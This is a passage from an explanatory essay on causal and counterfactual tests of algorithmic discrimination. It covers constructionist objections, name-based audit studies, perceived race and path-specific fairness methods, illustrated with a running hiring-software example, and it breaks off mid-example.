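Kohler-Hausmann explains the difference with diamond and graphite. Both consist of carbon atoms, and their different arrangements account for their different properties. If the atoms in a diamond were arranged as in graphite, the object would behave differently, but it would also be a different substance. She interprets statements about race similarly. When a white driver says "If I had been black, I would have gotten a ticket", she takes this as a description of how police treat two social types. Whether police ought to treat both alike is a question for moral theory.

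The critics therefore reject only those counterfactuals that require race to be a separable part of a person. But the constitutive question is hard to use in a rule for software, because no answer to it counts as a pass or a fail. Knowing how the meaning of race would change if neighborhoods were integrated does not settle whether an applicant should have scored 45 or 70. Kohler-Hausmann acknowledges that her definition of discrimination requires an account of what the category is and a moral theory of fair treatment, and she calls both "black boxes" that her article leaves unfilled.

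Hu (2022), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks a more practical question: when does a decision based on something correlated with race count as a decision based on race? She argues that a constructionist theory of race can answer this, while approaches that try to sort the causal effects of race into kinds fail to. Her approach would help an auditor decide which inputs to forbid if people could agree on what race consists of.

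Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to Pearl's question also applies to their own constitutive question. They doubt that the treatment of women in a world where equal numbers of men and women applied to math could show whether Berkeley discriminates in this one. But the constitutive question is about imaginary worlds of the same sort. It seems better suited to planning how to change a category than to detecting discrimination.

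### Tolbert's agnosticism

Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, defends a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on constitution: the evidence makes it reasonable to withhold judgment about whether race is a cause. The first premise is that when many unmeasured confounders affect the evidence that A causes Y, it is reasonable to withhold judgment about whether A causes Y. The second is that, for any outcome, the hypothesis that race causes it has many unmeasured confounders. A confounder is ordinarily a factor connected with both the supposed cause and the outcome that could explain why they go together, but Tolbert uses the word more broadly, to cover two problems.

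One is a lack of overlap between groups. To compare like with like, researchers need people of each race at every level of the other factors they adjust for. Statisticians call this condition *positivity* and write it as

Pr(A = a | X = x) ≥ ε > 0

for every category a and every combination x of the other factors that occurs in the population, where ε is some small positive number. In the hiring example, positivity would fail if nobody in category 1 had more than five years of experience and nobody in category 0 had fewer than six. No two applicants from different categories would then have the same experience, however many records the researchers collected. Overlap can also fail by chance in a small sample, which more data would fix.

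Tolbert argues that severe discrimination produces a lasting lack of overlap between the social positions that different groups occupy. Slavery in the United States kept enslaved people out of every privileged position, so nobody could observe how they would have fared in one. Today there is partial overlap. Affluent Black neighborhoods and poor white ones exist, but some places have very few of them.

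Tolbert uses this argument against the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who holds that societies create races by placing groups in a hierarchy. The more rigid the hierarchy, the less overlap, and the less anyone can learn about the effects of race. On this reasoning, reducing inequality would make the causal questions easier to answer, which Tolbert considers another argument for reparations.

Tolbert credits Daniel Malinsky with the objection that researchers shouldn't adjust for wealth or neighborhood, because these are mediators and adjusting for them hides part of race's effect. Tolbert replies that the influence runs both ways, because differences in wealth also help to create and maintain races. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a diagram can represent influence in both directions if its variables have dates. Family wealth at birth might affect how others classify a child,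 and that classification might affect the child's wealth at 40. Researchers could then adjust for family wealth at birth but not for wealth at 40. They would still need overlap in family wealth, so dating the variables reduces Tolbert's problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The other problem is ambiguity. Researchers once studied how total cholesterol affects heart disease, but total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. A diet that changes the total by a given amount can therefore do good or harm, depending on which type it changes. Tolbert thinks race is ambiguous in the same way on any theory that treats it as a cluster of other variables. In research on income, "Black" covers both recent Nigerian immigrants, who may have benefited from immigration rules that favor the highly educated, and Americans descended from enslaved people whose families never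 received the land the government had promised them. Tolbert suggests studying narrower variables, such as specific ancestry or immigration history, and withholding judgment about race itself.

For a counterfactual rule, lack of overlap only limits what researchers can estimate. Ambiguity is more serious than Tolbert's word "agnosticism" suggests, because it leaves no single effect to be agnostic about. Causal abstraction, a later repair, addresses whether race can still be a useful summary of narrower variables.

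### One applicant or a whole society

The Catholic example suggests a good reply to the modularity argument. Clara can stop going to Mass without changing what Catholicism is. Counterfactual fairness likewise concerns one applicant at a time. If one woman who applied to history had been a man, math would still have been seen as a male subject and sex would have had the same social meaning.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves warn against confusing what makes up a social category with what makes an individual a member of it. It may be part of the meaning of sex that few women apply to math, but one woman's application to history isn't part of what makes her a woman. They also hold that causes come before their effects. She was female for two decades before she applied, so by that criterion her sex looks like a cause of her choice.

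They could answer that causal diagrams represent general dependencies, and that individuals like John and Clara matter only as evidence about these dependencies. But a general dependency can hold for each individual change and still fail if everyone changes at once. One commuter may save ten minutes by switching to a side road, although the road would jam if every commuter switched.

Kohler-Hausmann argues that race has shaped so much of a person's life since birth that it makes no sense to imagine exactly the same person with a different race. This is a problem for tests that hold everything else fixed, but not for the plain test, which also lets the things race has shaped differ.

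The modularity argument is a stronger objection to tests that separate direct from indirect effects. Suppose that being in category 1 consists partly of losing two years of work to employers' prejudice. An applicant with A = 0 and only five years of experience would then be outside the category but still have part of what membership consists of. An auditor could enter those values into the software and get a score of 50, but it would be unclear what kind of person they described. It would also be unclear what it meant to attribute 20 of the 25 missing points to lost experience and five to the category itself. The comparison between 45 and 70 is less vulnerable to the argument because category and experience change together, though a critic could ask what else should change with them.

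Even where modularity fails, "incoherent" may be too strong a word. Pearl has answered other critics of modularity by saying that an analyst can represent an intervention in symbols without being able to carry it out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that social objects turn into something else when one tries to intervene on them, just as a water molecule becomes a hydroxide ion when it loses a hydrogen atom. But chemists know how hydroxide ions behave, and they can sensibly ask what would happen if a water molecule lost a hydrogen atom, as long as they don't assume the result would still behave like water. Likewise, a non-modular model of sex may give false answers to an intelligible question.

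### Thick and thin constructionism

The fourth premise also depends on which kind of constructionism is correct. On a *thick* version such as Kohler-Hausmann's, belonging to a race consists partly of having a certain social position, including the opportunities and treatment that go with it. This sense of "thick" is unrelated to thick ethical concepts. On a *thin* version, a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry. Society chose to sort people by these features and could have chosen others, but the treatment that follows results from the sorting and is not part of anyone's race.

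According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some constructionists find race inconceivable without a racial hierarchy, while others think races could exist on equal terms. The answer affects which counterfactuals make sense. Two epidemiologists have proposed measuring the health gap that would remain if Black and white Americans had the same distribution of family and neighborhood socioeconomic status. Kohler-Hausmann asks why anyone should expect race to be related to health in the same way in such a different society. The proposal has a further problem if race requires hierarchy, because it then comes close to imagining a society without race, but otherwise it is at least intelligible.

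Thin constructionists can reject the fourth premise, since on their view work experience and choice of course are effects of race. Kohler-Hausmann would object that they reduce race to its signs, and so can't explain why racial discrimination is worse than a dislike of freckles. They can reply, like the legislators in the earlobe society, that it is worse because of how people treat those who have the signs. Their position still doesn't settle which change the test refers to, since a person's appearance could have been different while their ancestors stayed the same.

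Accepting the thick version doesn't rule out every causal diagram either. Modularity fails only for features that are constituents of the category, and a clerk's typing speed is presumably not part of race on any theory. An auditor would need a list of the constituents to know which arrows to remove, and Kohler-Hausmann leaves that list unspecified. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, shows that constructionists can build formal models of discrimination. In its model, people use observable characteristics both to place others in racial categories and to make decisions about them, and discrimination means acting on the identity they perceive.

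### Age and disability

Discrimination rules often cover age and disability as well, and the modularity argument doesn't apply to them equally. A person's age is the time since their birth, which doesn't depend on social meaning. Being "old" may have a social meaning that includes retirement and a reputation for being slow with new technology, but a rule can refer to the number of years instead. Age does create its own arithmetic problem, because an applicant of 55 with 35 years of experience couldn't have been 25 with the same experience. The plain test avoids this problem by letting experience fall along with age.

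Disability is closer to race. Some people understand it as a medical condition, while the *social model* of disability locates it in the barriers society puts in front of people with certain bodies. "If the applicant had not been disabled" can therefore mean that the applicant's body was different or that their surroundings were. *Caused by Race or Caused by Racism?* draws on disability studies to argue that competing accounts of a socially constructed group produce different counterfactuals and systematically different estimates of causal effects.

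Suppose the hiring software awards ten points for each year of experience, and a wheelchair user missed one year of work for surgery and another because the only available job was up a flight of stairs. The applicant would have scored 20 points higher with a different body and ten points higher if there had been a ramp. Both counterfactuals have an answer, but an auditor can't choose between them without deciding what disability is.

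## Testing a signal or a perception instead of the category

An auditor may be able to detect discrimination without first deciding what race or disability is. The auditor changes a *cue* that the decision-maker can see, such as a name, while keeping the applicant's category the same, and checks whether the decision changes. Supporters of this approach disagree about how the cue relates to the category, and their answers affect what the test can establish.

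The best-known example is an *audit study*, an experiment that submits matched cases differing in a cue. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. Most ads received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name like Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones and the other a name like Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

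To find first names, Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth records for names much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records, because many respondents didn't recognize them as such.

Applicants with white-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 résumés, and applicants with Black-sounding names about one for every 15. White-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks, the same increase that eight more years of experience would bring. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names to résumés at random, so differences in qualifications can't explain the gap. They note that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how a name sounds. To check whether employers might have been reacting to social class,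 they compared each name's callbacks with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship.

The same test works on the hiring software from the running example. Suppose the software infers an applicant's category from the name and subtracts five points if it infers category 1. An applicant called Jamal with six years of experience scores 10 × 6 − 5 = 55 and misses the shortlist. With the name Greg, the same file scores 60 and makes it. The auditor doesn't need to estimate how much experience Jamal would have had in the other category, because his actual experience is already in the file. Under the plain counterfactual test, he would instead have eight years of experience and a score of 80. The name test is easier to interpret because it leaves out any effect of his category on his career before he applied.

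### Perceived race

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose that researchers study perceptions of race and sex instead of the traits themselves. A researcher can randomly assign what an employer believes about an applicant's race, but not the race itself.

This change also helps with *post-treatment bias*, the error that can arise when researchers adjust for something the cause has already affected. If the cause is a person's race, almost everything on a résumé comes after it, but if the cause is an employer's perception of race, it begins much later. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, suggests dating the cause to the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Jamal's six years of experience come before that moment, so researchers can hold them fixed.

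Weinberger agrees that an audit study concerns what the employer thought, but he thinks the proposal is too specific. A gap in callbacks can reveal discrimination even if nobody knows how many people were on the hiring committee or when each of them noticed the name. He also warns against replacing race with perceived race throughout a causal model. If earlier discrimination kept a candidate from gaining qualifications, the current employer's perception of her race does not explain why she lacks them. He accepts that earlier employers' perceptions might explain it, but researchers would then have to explain why so many people perceived her the same way.

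### One stick from a bundle

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can change. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, quotes a summary that lists skin color, neighborhood, language and socioeconomic status among these elements. Researchers can expose people to a racial cue, as in the résumé experiment, or compare members of one racial group who differ in a single element.

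*Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a set of lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), recommends choosing an element of race that matters to the research question, can be changed and closely tracks racial category. Surnames can meet these conditions. In one table in the slides, about 90% of people named Washington are Black and 98% of people named Yoder are white. But one element can't stand in for all the others. The slides cite findings that skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial categories do in Haiti, while the categories play a larger role in Guatemala.

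Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, likes the proposal but suspects that these studies change the conditions in which people encounter race, rather than race itself or any part of it. This fairly describes the résumé experiment, because its applicants were fictitious and had no race to change.

Kohler-Hausmann has a different worry, that changing one element could alter how the others make up race. If researchers flooded a city with résumés from people called Jamal, for example, employers might change their minds about how common the name is among Black people. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* replies that researchers can usually ignore this effect in a small audit, though not in a sweeping policy change.

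Weinberger's main objection is that calling a name part of race doesn't explain why the researchers chose the names they did. If distinctively African-American names are elements of race, Maurice and Jerome should have served as well as Jamal. But they were unsuitable because employers might not have inferred anything about race from them.

### What an intervention does to a name

For that reason, Weinberger treats the name as a *signal* of race, something that carries information about race without being part of it. Let A be race, N the name and Y the employer's response:

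A → N → Y

An ordinary intervention on N cuts the arrow from A to N. Suppose that half of all applicants are Black, and that 90% of those named Washington are. If an experimenter reassigned all the names at random, only about half of the people named Washington would be Black, and an employer who knew this could no longer infer anyone's race from a name. But a gap in callbacks is evidence of racial discrimination only if employers infer race from names.

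Weinberger's solution is to choose the names by asking what an applicant would be called in each category. If n₁ is a name that the applicant would plausibly have in category 1 and n₀ a name that they would plausibly have in category 0, the test measures

P(Y = 1 | do(N = n₀)) − P(Y = 1 | do(N = n₁)),

where Y = 1 means a callback. An experimenter could calculate this difference for any two names, including two white-sounding ones. It measures an effect of race only because n₀ and n₁ are the names that go with different races outside the experiment. If race affects callbacks only through the name, the difference is the whole effect of race on callbacks. Otherwise it is the part of the effect that travels through the name.

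Random assignment breaks the link between name and race among the invented applicants, but it doesn't change what employers believe about names, because they formed those beliefs by meeting real people.

Sometimes researchers can block a signal instead of changing it. Weinberger discusses a study by Grogger and Ridgeway that compared the racial disparity in police traffic stops by day and by night. If officers can't see a driver's race in the dark, the night-time disparity shows what to expect when race doesn't affect their decisions to stop cars. A larger disparity by day is then evidence of discrimination.

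This also gives Weinberger an answer to Kohler-Hausmann's island of Royals. A researcher could give a commoner a purple cape and a stick and see whether people step off the sidewalk. The experiment would show whether people on that sidewalk treat Royals differently, but not why Royals have privileges or whether they should.

### Which signals should change

A résumé may contain several signals of race, including the applicant's college, neighborhood and work history. An auditor has to decide which to change along with the name. Weinberger argues that this decision is partly normative. Qualifications carry information about race because earlier discrimination affects them. A researcher who holds them fixed assumes that an employer may consider them without discriminating. Many people would accept that assumption, but data on race and qualifications can't establish it.

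The choice is harder when people meet in person. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, some academics staged a play in which a man spoke Hillary Clinton's lines and a woman spoke Donald Trump's, both copying the original gestures. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. This might suggest that Clinton's gender had not hurt her, unless people interpret a smile differently on a man, in which case perhaps the actor should have smiled less. The same could be true of his posture, tone and much else.

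Weinberger accepts that if there is no clear limit to what we must change to imagine Clinton as a man, the claim that gender affected how people treated her has no clear causal meaning. Asking how they would have treated her as a man then becomes hard to distinguish from asking how people treat male and female politicians in general. A résumé is much easier because the employer sees only a page. He wants to keep causal tests where they work because the law usually lets employers reject applicants out of simple dislike, and a court couldn't distinguish such a rejection from racial discrimination without some way of separating race from an applicant's other traits.

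As he acknowledges, his method doesn't separate race from social class, because anyone choosing the signals must already have some view of how to distinguish the two. The check on mothers' education reduces the worry that employers in the résumé experiment reacted to class. But other researchers have found that Black-sounding names lead people to form beliefs about an applicant's class and criminal record. To decide whether those beliefs distort a measurement of racial discrimination or are part of what it should measure, we have to decide what employers may fairly take into account.

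### The same page under two names

Even if only the name on a page changes, the reader may interpret the rest of the page differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that perceiving someone's race changes how people interpret everything else about that person.

They imagine a society that divides people into witches and muggles. An anthropologist shows people there a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick, and records who screams. Some see her in a pointed hat, with warts on her nose, and others see her in a flat hat without warts. The first group sees a witch casting a spell with a wand, and the second sees a woman talking to herself and waving a branch, so the two groups do not see the same action performed by different kinds of people.

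Their more realistic example is a prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone after an arrest. Researchers usually define the effect of perceived race as

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)],

where E is the average over cases, Y is the decision, D is the race the prosecutor perceives (b for Black, w for white), and X is the rest of the file, such as the number of earlier arrests. Since X = x appears on both sides, only race seems to differ. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann replace X with a combined term, DX, whose value is bx on one side and wx on the other. A prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may find a clean record more surprising for a Black defendant than for a white one. If the file says that both arrests took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the location may seem unremarkable for the Black defendant and odd for the white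 one.

Psychological experiments support this account. In one they cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent if they took the person pushing to be Black. Signs of status also affect how people perceive race. In another experiment, people were more likely to classify someone in high-status clothing as white. Bertrand and Mullainathan's results fit the same pattern. Stronger résumés received nearly 30% more callbacks than weaker ones when the name sounded white, but the improvement was smaller when the name sounded Black.

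*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* concludes that replacing race with perceived race leaves the modularity problem unsolved. If nobody can separate race from education and work history, nobody can separate the perception of race from the perception of those things either.

This is a good objection to the claim that a name test isolates perceived race, but the result of the test can still have a clear meaning. Suppose the hiring software awards ten points per year of experience to someone called Greg and eight to someone called Jamal. With six years each, they score 60 and 48, and with ten years each, 100 and 80. Because the gap grows with experience, it makes little sense to ask how many of the missing points are due to the name and how many to the experience. But a rule that two files that differ only in the name must receive the same score still has a definite meaning, and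 the software breaks it.

Whether that rule is right is a separate question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mention a study that found prosecutors charged white people arrested for misdemeanors more often than Black people arrested on the same charges with the same number of earlier arrests. On the usual definition, this is discrimination against white people. Someone who thinks prosecutors should take discriminatory policing into account when they read an arrest record might disagree. Researchers who match people on their records therefore assume that people with the same record deserve the same treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want them to state and defend such assumptions. They don't reject empirical tests of discrimination or dispute the moral conclusions people have drawn from studies like Bertrand and Mullainathan's.

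### Does the signal view make race too thin?

Weinberger says his account is compatible with race being a social construction. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Buyers pay far more for an original than for a nearly identical forgery, and this preference is a social fact. Nobody can test it by turning a forgery into an original, but a researcher could label an original as a forgery and see what buyers would offer. The label is only a signal of authenticity. He argues that people in a society can likewise treat race as a status distinct from the names and accents they use to detect it.

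*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* objects that this separation will eventually leave the category of race with very little content. Names, universities, socioeconomic status and relations of subordination would all have to count as signals, because treating any of them as a constituent of race would bring back the modularity problem. The result would be thin constructionism, which critics like Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

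The objection is strong against a single causal diagram showing race and all its signals, but weaker against a test that changes one name. A Black man can be called Greg, just as a woman can apply to math, so changing the name doesn't change his race. His other traits can be constituents of race without affecting the comparison. Weinberger can therefore say that race made a difference to an employer's decision through a name without denying the thick view. He would have more trouble explaining how race affected someone's whole career, because researchers would then have to separate race from the social position that the thick view treats as part of race.

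### A white applicant named Jamal

When an employer mistakes a white applicant for a Black one, the signal the employer responds to doesn't match the applicant's racial category. Singh and Wodak (2024), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, consider an employer who rejects an application because of the stereotypically Black name Jamal. Jamal is Black in one version of the case and white in the other.

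US courts disagree about whether discrimination law covers such mistakes. Nathanial Burrage, who is African-American, sued his employer, FedEx Freight, after coworkers harassed him and called him "the Mexican". In 2012 a federal court ruled for the company, holding that Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, doesn't protect people whose national origin others have mistaken. Other courts have extended discrimination law to people in his position.

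Weinberger suggests that a signal must track the category for its effects to count as effects of the category. He acknowledges the "potentially controversial consequence" that the white Jamal has not suffered racial discrimination. He replies that the law is mainly concerned with a society in which people usually identify one another's race correctly, so researchers are not trying to study occasional mistakes. Singh and Wodak show that mistakes can be more than occasional. Americans often mistake Sikhs for Muslims and attack them for it, in some ways possibly more often than they attack actual Muslims, because turbans and beards are more typical of Sikhs.

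Singh and Wodak argue that perceived race explains the employer's action in both versions of the Jamal case. When Jamal is white, the employer's belief that he is Black is enough to explain the rejection. The employer has the same belief when Jamal is Black, so his actual race adds nothing to the explanation. They also argue that the reasons for which someone acts depend on what is in their mind. If Rodrigo is getting ready to collect his aunt from a 5 p.m. flight and doesn't notice an announcement that it is delayed, the announcement doesn't change his reason for getting ready. Similarly, an employer who believes that Jamal is Black has the same reason for rejecting him whether or not the belief is true.

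The argument about reasons may not apply to software, which may not have reasons, but the argument about redundancy easily does. If the software receives only a file, two applicants with identical files get the same score whatever their actual race. Both Jamals score 55 with six years of experience, and both would score 60 if they were named Greg. An auditor can therefore find, without knowing any applicant's race, that the software breaks a rule against being influenced by racial cues. The disagreement about misperception matters more to a court deciding whether the white Jamal can sue.

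In another of Singh and Wodak's cases, a rule about perceptions gives a different verdict from the plain counterfactual test. Mary is Black, and being Black somehow led her to become a Mormon. An employer who knows nothing about her race rejects her out of prejudice against Mormons. Had Mary not been Black, she might have got the job, so under the plain test her race affected the decision. Singh and Wodak call this religious discrimination, not racial discrimination, because her race played no part in the employer's thinking. A rule about perceptions would give the same result. But it would not cover some practices that many people want to forbid, such as *redlining*, in which lenders treat neighborhoods with many minority residents differently without considering any individual's race. Weinberger excludes such indirect proxies from his analysis.

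A name test can also miss discrimination that does depend on identifying an applicant's race. If the hiring software infers Jamal's race from his address instead of his name, his file scores 55 under either name. The auditor would find no difference, even though the software still takes off five points. Name-swap audits of language models have the same limitation whenever the rest of the text reveals a person's race.

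## Forbidding some causal paths and allowing others

The plain counterfactual test forbids every effect of a person's category, including some that many people find acceptable, while a name test covers only the cue that the auditor changes. Many researchers want a rule in between that forbids a category from influencing a decision along some causal paths and allows it along others. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives the example of a construction firm. An applicant's sex may affect how many children they have and how well they do on a strength test. Nabi and Shpitser would not let the firm consider sex directly or count children against an applicant. They would let it use the strength test, though they would object to a similar test for accountants.

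A rule can also allow the direct path and forbid an indirect one. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) mentions a college that openly considers race under an affirmative action policy but wants to keep cultural bias in standardized tests from affecting whom it admits.

### Changing the category along one path

In the hiring example, an applicant's category affects the score along two paths, directly (A → S) and through experience (A → E → S). Let E(a) be the experience an applicant would have had in category a, and S(a, e) the software's score for someone in category a with experience e. For the applicant in category 1 with five years of experience, E(1) = 5 and E(0) = 7.

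A *nested counterfactual* puts one of these inside the other. S(0, E(1)) is the applicant's score if the software received category 0 but the applicant still had the experience of someone who had lived in category 1. The example has four such combinations:

| Where the category changes to 0 | Nested counterfactual | Score | Shortlisted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | S(1, E(1)) = 10 × 5 − 5 | 45 | No |
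| Direct path only | S(0, E(1)) = 10 × 5 | 50 | No |
| Through experience only | S(1, E(0)) = 10 × 7 − 5 | 65 | Yes |
| Both paths | S(0, E(0)) = 10 × 7 | 70 | Yes |

The software still breaks the plain rule, but changing the category on the direct path alone adds only five points and does not change the decision. This applicant therefore has no grounds for complaint under a rule against direct influence on decisions. That rule would help someone in category 1 with six years of experience, whose score would rise from 55 to 60 with the same change.

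Researchers distinguish two kinds of direct effect. The *controlled direct effect* holds the mediator at a value e that the analyst chooses, so here it is S(0, e) − S(1, e), or five points for any e. The *natural direct effect* leaves the mediator at the value it would have had without the change in category, and is S(0, E(1)) − S(1, E(1)) = 50 − 45 = 5. The *natural indirect effect* changes only the mediator, and is S(1, E(0)) − S(1, E(1)) = 65 − 45 = 20. Path-specific effects extend this principle to larger diagrams by having variables respond to the new category along the chosen paths and to the old category along all the others.

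Analysts usually average these effects over a population, which can hide discrimination. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that the natural direct effect of sex on admission can be zero when one department favors men and another favors women. The controlled direct effect in each department would reveal both biases.

The five direct and 20 indirect points add up to the full 25 only because the software subtracts the same five points whatever the applicant's experience. Suppose it instead used the two rates from the example of Greg and Jamal, ten points per year of experience in category 0 and eight in category 1. The applicant would then score 8 × 5 = 40. Changing the category directly gives 50, changing it through experience gives 8 × 7 = 56, and changing both gives 70. The combined gain is 30 points, four more than the sum of the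 separate gains of 10 and 16, because each of the two extra years is worth two more points at the higher rate. Nabi and Shpitser define the indirect effect as what remains after the direct change, here 70 − 50 = 20, so the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. Under this definition the four points count as part of the indirect effect, but if the changes were made in the opposite order, they would count as part of the direct effect.

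It may seem odd to imagine someone who is in one category for one purpose and in a different category for another. To make sense of this, Nabi and Shpitser suggest thinking of a cause that has separable parts. Smoking, for example, exposes people to both smoke and nicotine, while a nicotine patch supplies only the nicotine. Pearl similarly imagined women applying to the departments they would have chosen anyway but giving their sex as male on the form. A US appeals court used a similar idea in 1996 when it asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if an employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

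### Labeling variables

A diagram with many variables can have very many paths. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) consider judging each path tedious and propose labeling variables instead. A *resolving variable* is one that the category influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A *proxy* is an observable consequence of the category, such as a name, that should not affect the prediction.

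Each label goes with a different default. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptical view, every path from the category to the prediction is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. If experience is a resolving variable, the hiring software fails because of its five-point deduction, but the score 10E passes. If no variable is resolving, 10E fails too. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy.

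The benevolent view leads to a test that never changes anyone's category. A prediction R is free of proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′ of the proxy P,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

Suppose earlier employers reacted to applicants' names, so that having a name typical of category 1 (N = 1) reduces a person's experience by two years, and years of experience are E = 6 − 2N + U. The score 10E leaves out the name but still fails, because it equals 60 − 20N + 10U. The score 10E + 20N passes, because it equals 60 + 10U. Kilbertus and colleagues derive corrections of this kind for linear models, and prove that leaving out the proxy is enough when it affects none of the other inputs.

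However, people disagree about what a proxy is. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveys earlier definitions and finds that some depend on statistical association, some on causal effects and some on intentions. An address that merely correlates with race could be a proxy under a statistical definition but not under a causal one.

### Constraining the model or correcting the person

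Nabi and Shpitser forbid particular causal paths rather than whole variables. They look for the probability distribution closest to the real data that keeps the effect along the forbidden paths within chosen limits. They call this distribution a "fair world" and make all predictions from it. They tried this on the COMPAS data, predicting whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. For illustration, they allowed race to affect the prediction through prior convictions and forbade only the direct path. In an unconstrained model, changing race from Caucasian to African-American along that path multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. Limiting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Simply removing race reduced it to 64.0%.

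The method has to ignore some of the information about each person. If the path through experience is forbidden, Nabi and Shpitser can't use an applicant's real experience, because it comes from the actual world and not the fair one. Instead, they average over the experience people would have in the fair world. Two applicants in category 1, one with five years of experience and the other with three, would then get the same prediction if nothing else distinguished them.

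*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) avoids this loss by correcting each person's record. The method follows the same three steps as the plain test, but sets the category to a baseline value only on the forbidden links. With both paths forbidden and category 0 as the baseline, the two applicants' experience becomes seven and five years and their scores become 70 and 50, so the more experienced applicant keeps the advantage. But the correction assumes that each person's background factor U would be the same in either category, the kind of assumption that Silva says no experiment can check.

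### Explaining a gap between groups

Other researchers start from an observed disparity and ask which paths produced it. In 2018, Zhang and Bareinboim divided such a disparity into a direct part, an indirect part, and a spurious part due to shared causes.

Suppose that applicants in category 1 also tend to come from a town with few jobs, which leaves them with a further year less experience on average, and that moving someone to category 0 would not change where they grew up. They now average three years of experience and a score of 25, while category 0 averages six years and 60. Had the applicants in category 1 been in category 0, they would have averaged five years and scored 50. The ten points between 50 and 60 are the spurious part of the gap. If they had the experience they actually have but the software still treated them as category 0, they would average 30, an indirect loss of 20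 points. The software's own deduction removes the remaining five points, which brings the average to 25.

Rho and colleagues used these measures to analyze COMPAS. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that the division does not separate fair indirect routes from unfair ones. The 20 points could come partly from employers' prejudice and partly from career choices that nobody wants to correct.

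*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses US law to interpret each part of a disparity. It links the direct effect to *disparate treatment*, in which a decision-maker uses the protected trait itself. The other parts matter for *disparate impact*, in which a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another. An employer can defend such a practice as a *business necessity*, for example because it is relevant to the job. The analyst therefore measures how much of the disparity comes from paths that business necessity doesn't cover.

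The choice of paths also connects demographic parity and predictive parity, two statistical criteria that other researchers had proved incompatible. Predictive parity concerns whether predictions are equally informative about each group. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) argue in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* that the two criteria lie on a single spectrum, and that a rule's position on it depends on how many of the causal paths count as business necessity.

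*Mind the Gap* (2024) adds a distinction between strong and weak necessity. If a path is strongly necessary, any disparity along it is acceptable. If it is only weakly necessary, it may carry a disparity into the score, but turning the score into a decision must not enlarge that disparity. For example, if a small difference in experience gives two applicants scores of 59 and 61, a cutoff of 60 turns the first applicant's slight disadvantage into a rejection.

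### When one variable lies on both kinds of path

An auditor who can run the hiring software can find the direct effect by entering category 0 with five years of experience and reading off the result, 50. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) observes that without such access, nobody can confirm that there is no direct effect on any individual.

Auditors of human decisions have only records, which may omit something that affects both the mediator and the decision. Ambition, for instance, might help an applicant both gain experience and interview well. If members of category 1 had to be more ambitious to get five years of experience, comparing applicants with equal experience would make discrimination against them look smaller than it is.

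Bhadane and colleagues devised a statistical test that allows for an unrecorded factor of this kind. It assumes that the category shares no hidden cause with the mediator or the decision. Under that assumption, the data must satisfy certain inequalities if the category has no direct effect. A violation therefore reveals a direct effect, but satisfying the inequalities doesn't rule one out.

Nabi and Shpitser list several other options. Researchers can try to measure the missing factor or calculate bounds on the effect. They can also limit a broader effect that they can estimate and that includes the forbidden path, provided the effects along the different paths don't cancel out. Nabi and Shpitser reject a proposal to delete arrows from the diagram until the effect can be calculated, calling this "redefining success".

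Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that some path-specific effects remain out of reach even with unlimited experiments. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, run into this limit when they apply path-specific effects to AI agents. It arises when the category influences a variable that leads to the decision both along a chosen path and along one outside the chosen set. A small example has a degree Q, a test T and a decision D:

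A → Q → D

A → Q → T → D

Half the people in each category have a degree. Everyone with a degree passes the test, nobody else does, and the employer shortlists people who have the degree and pass the test. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, T = Q and D = Q × T. Suppose a rule lets the category affect the decision through the degree itself, but not through the test. For someone in category 1, the rule then asks about

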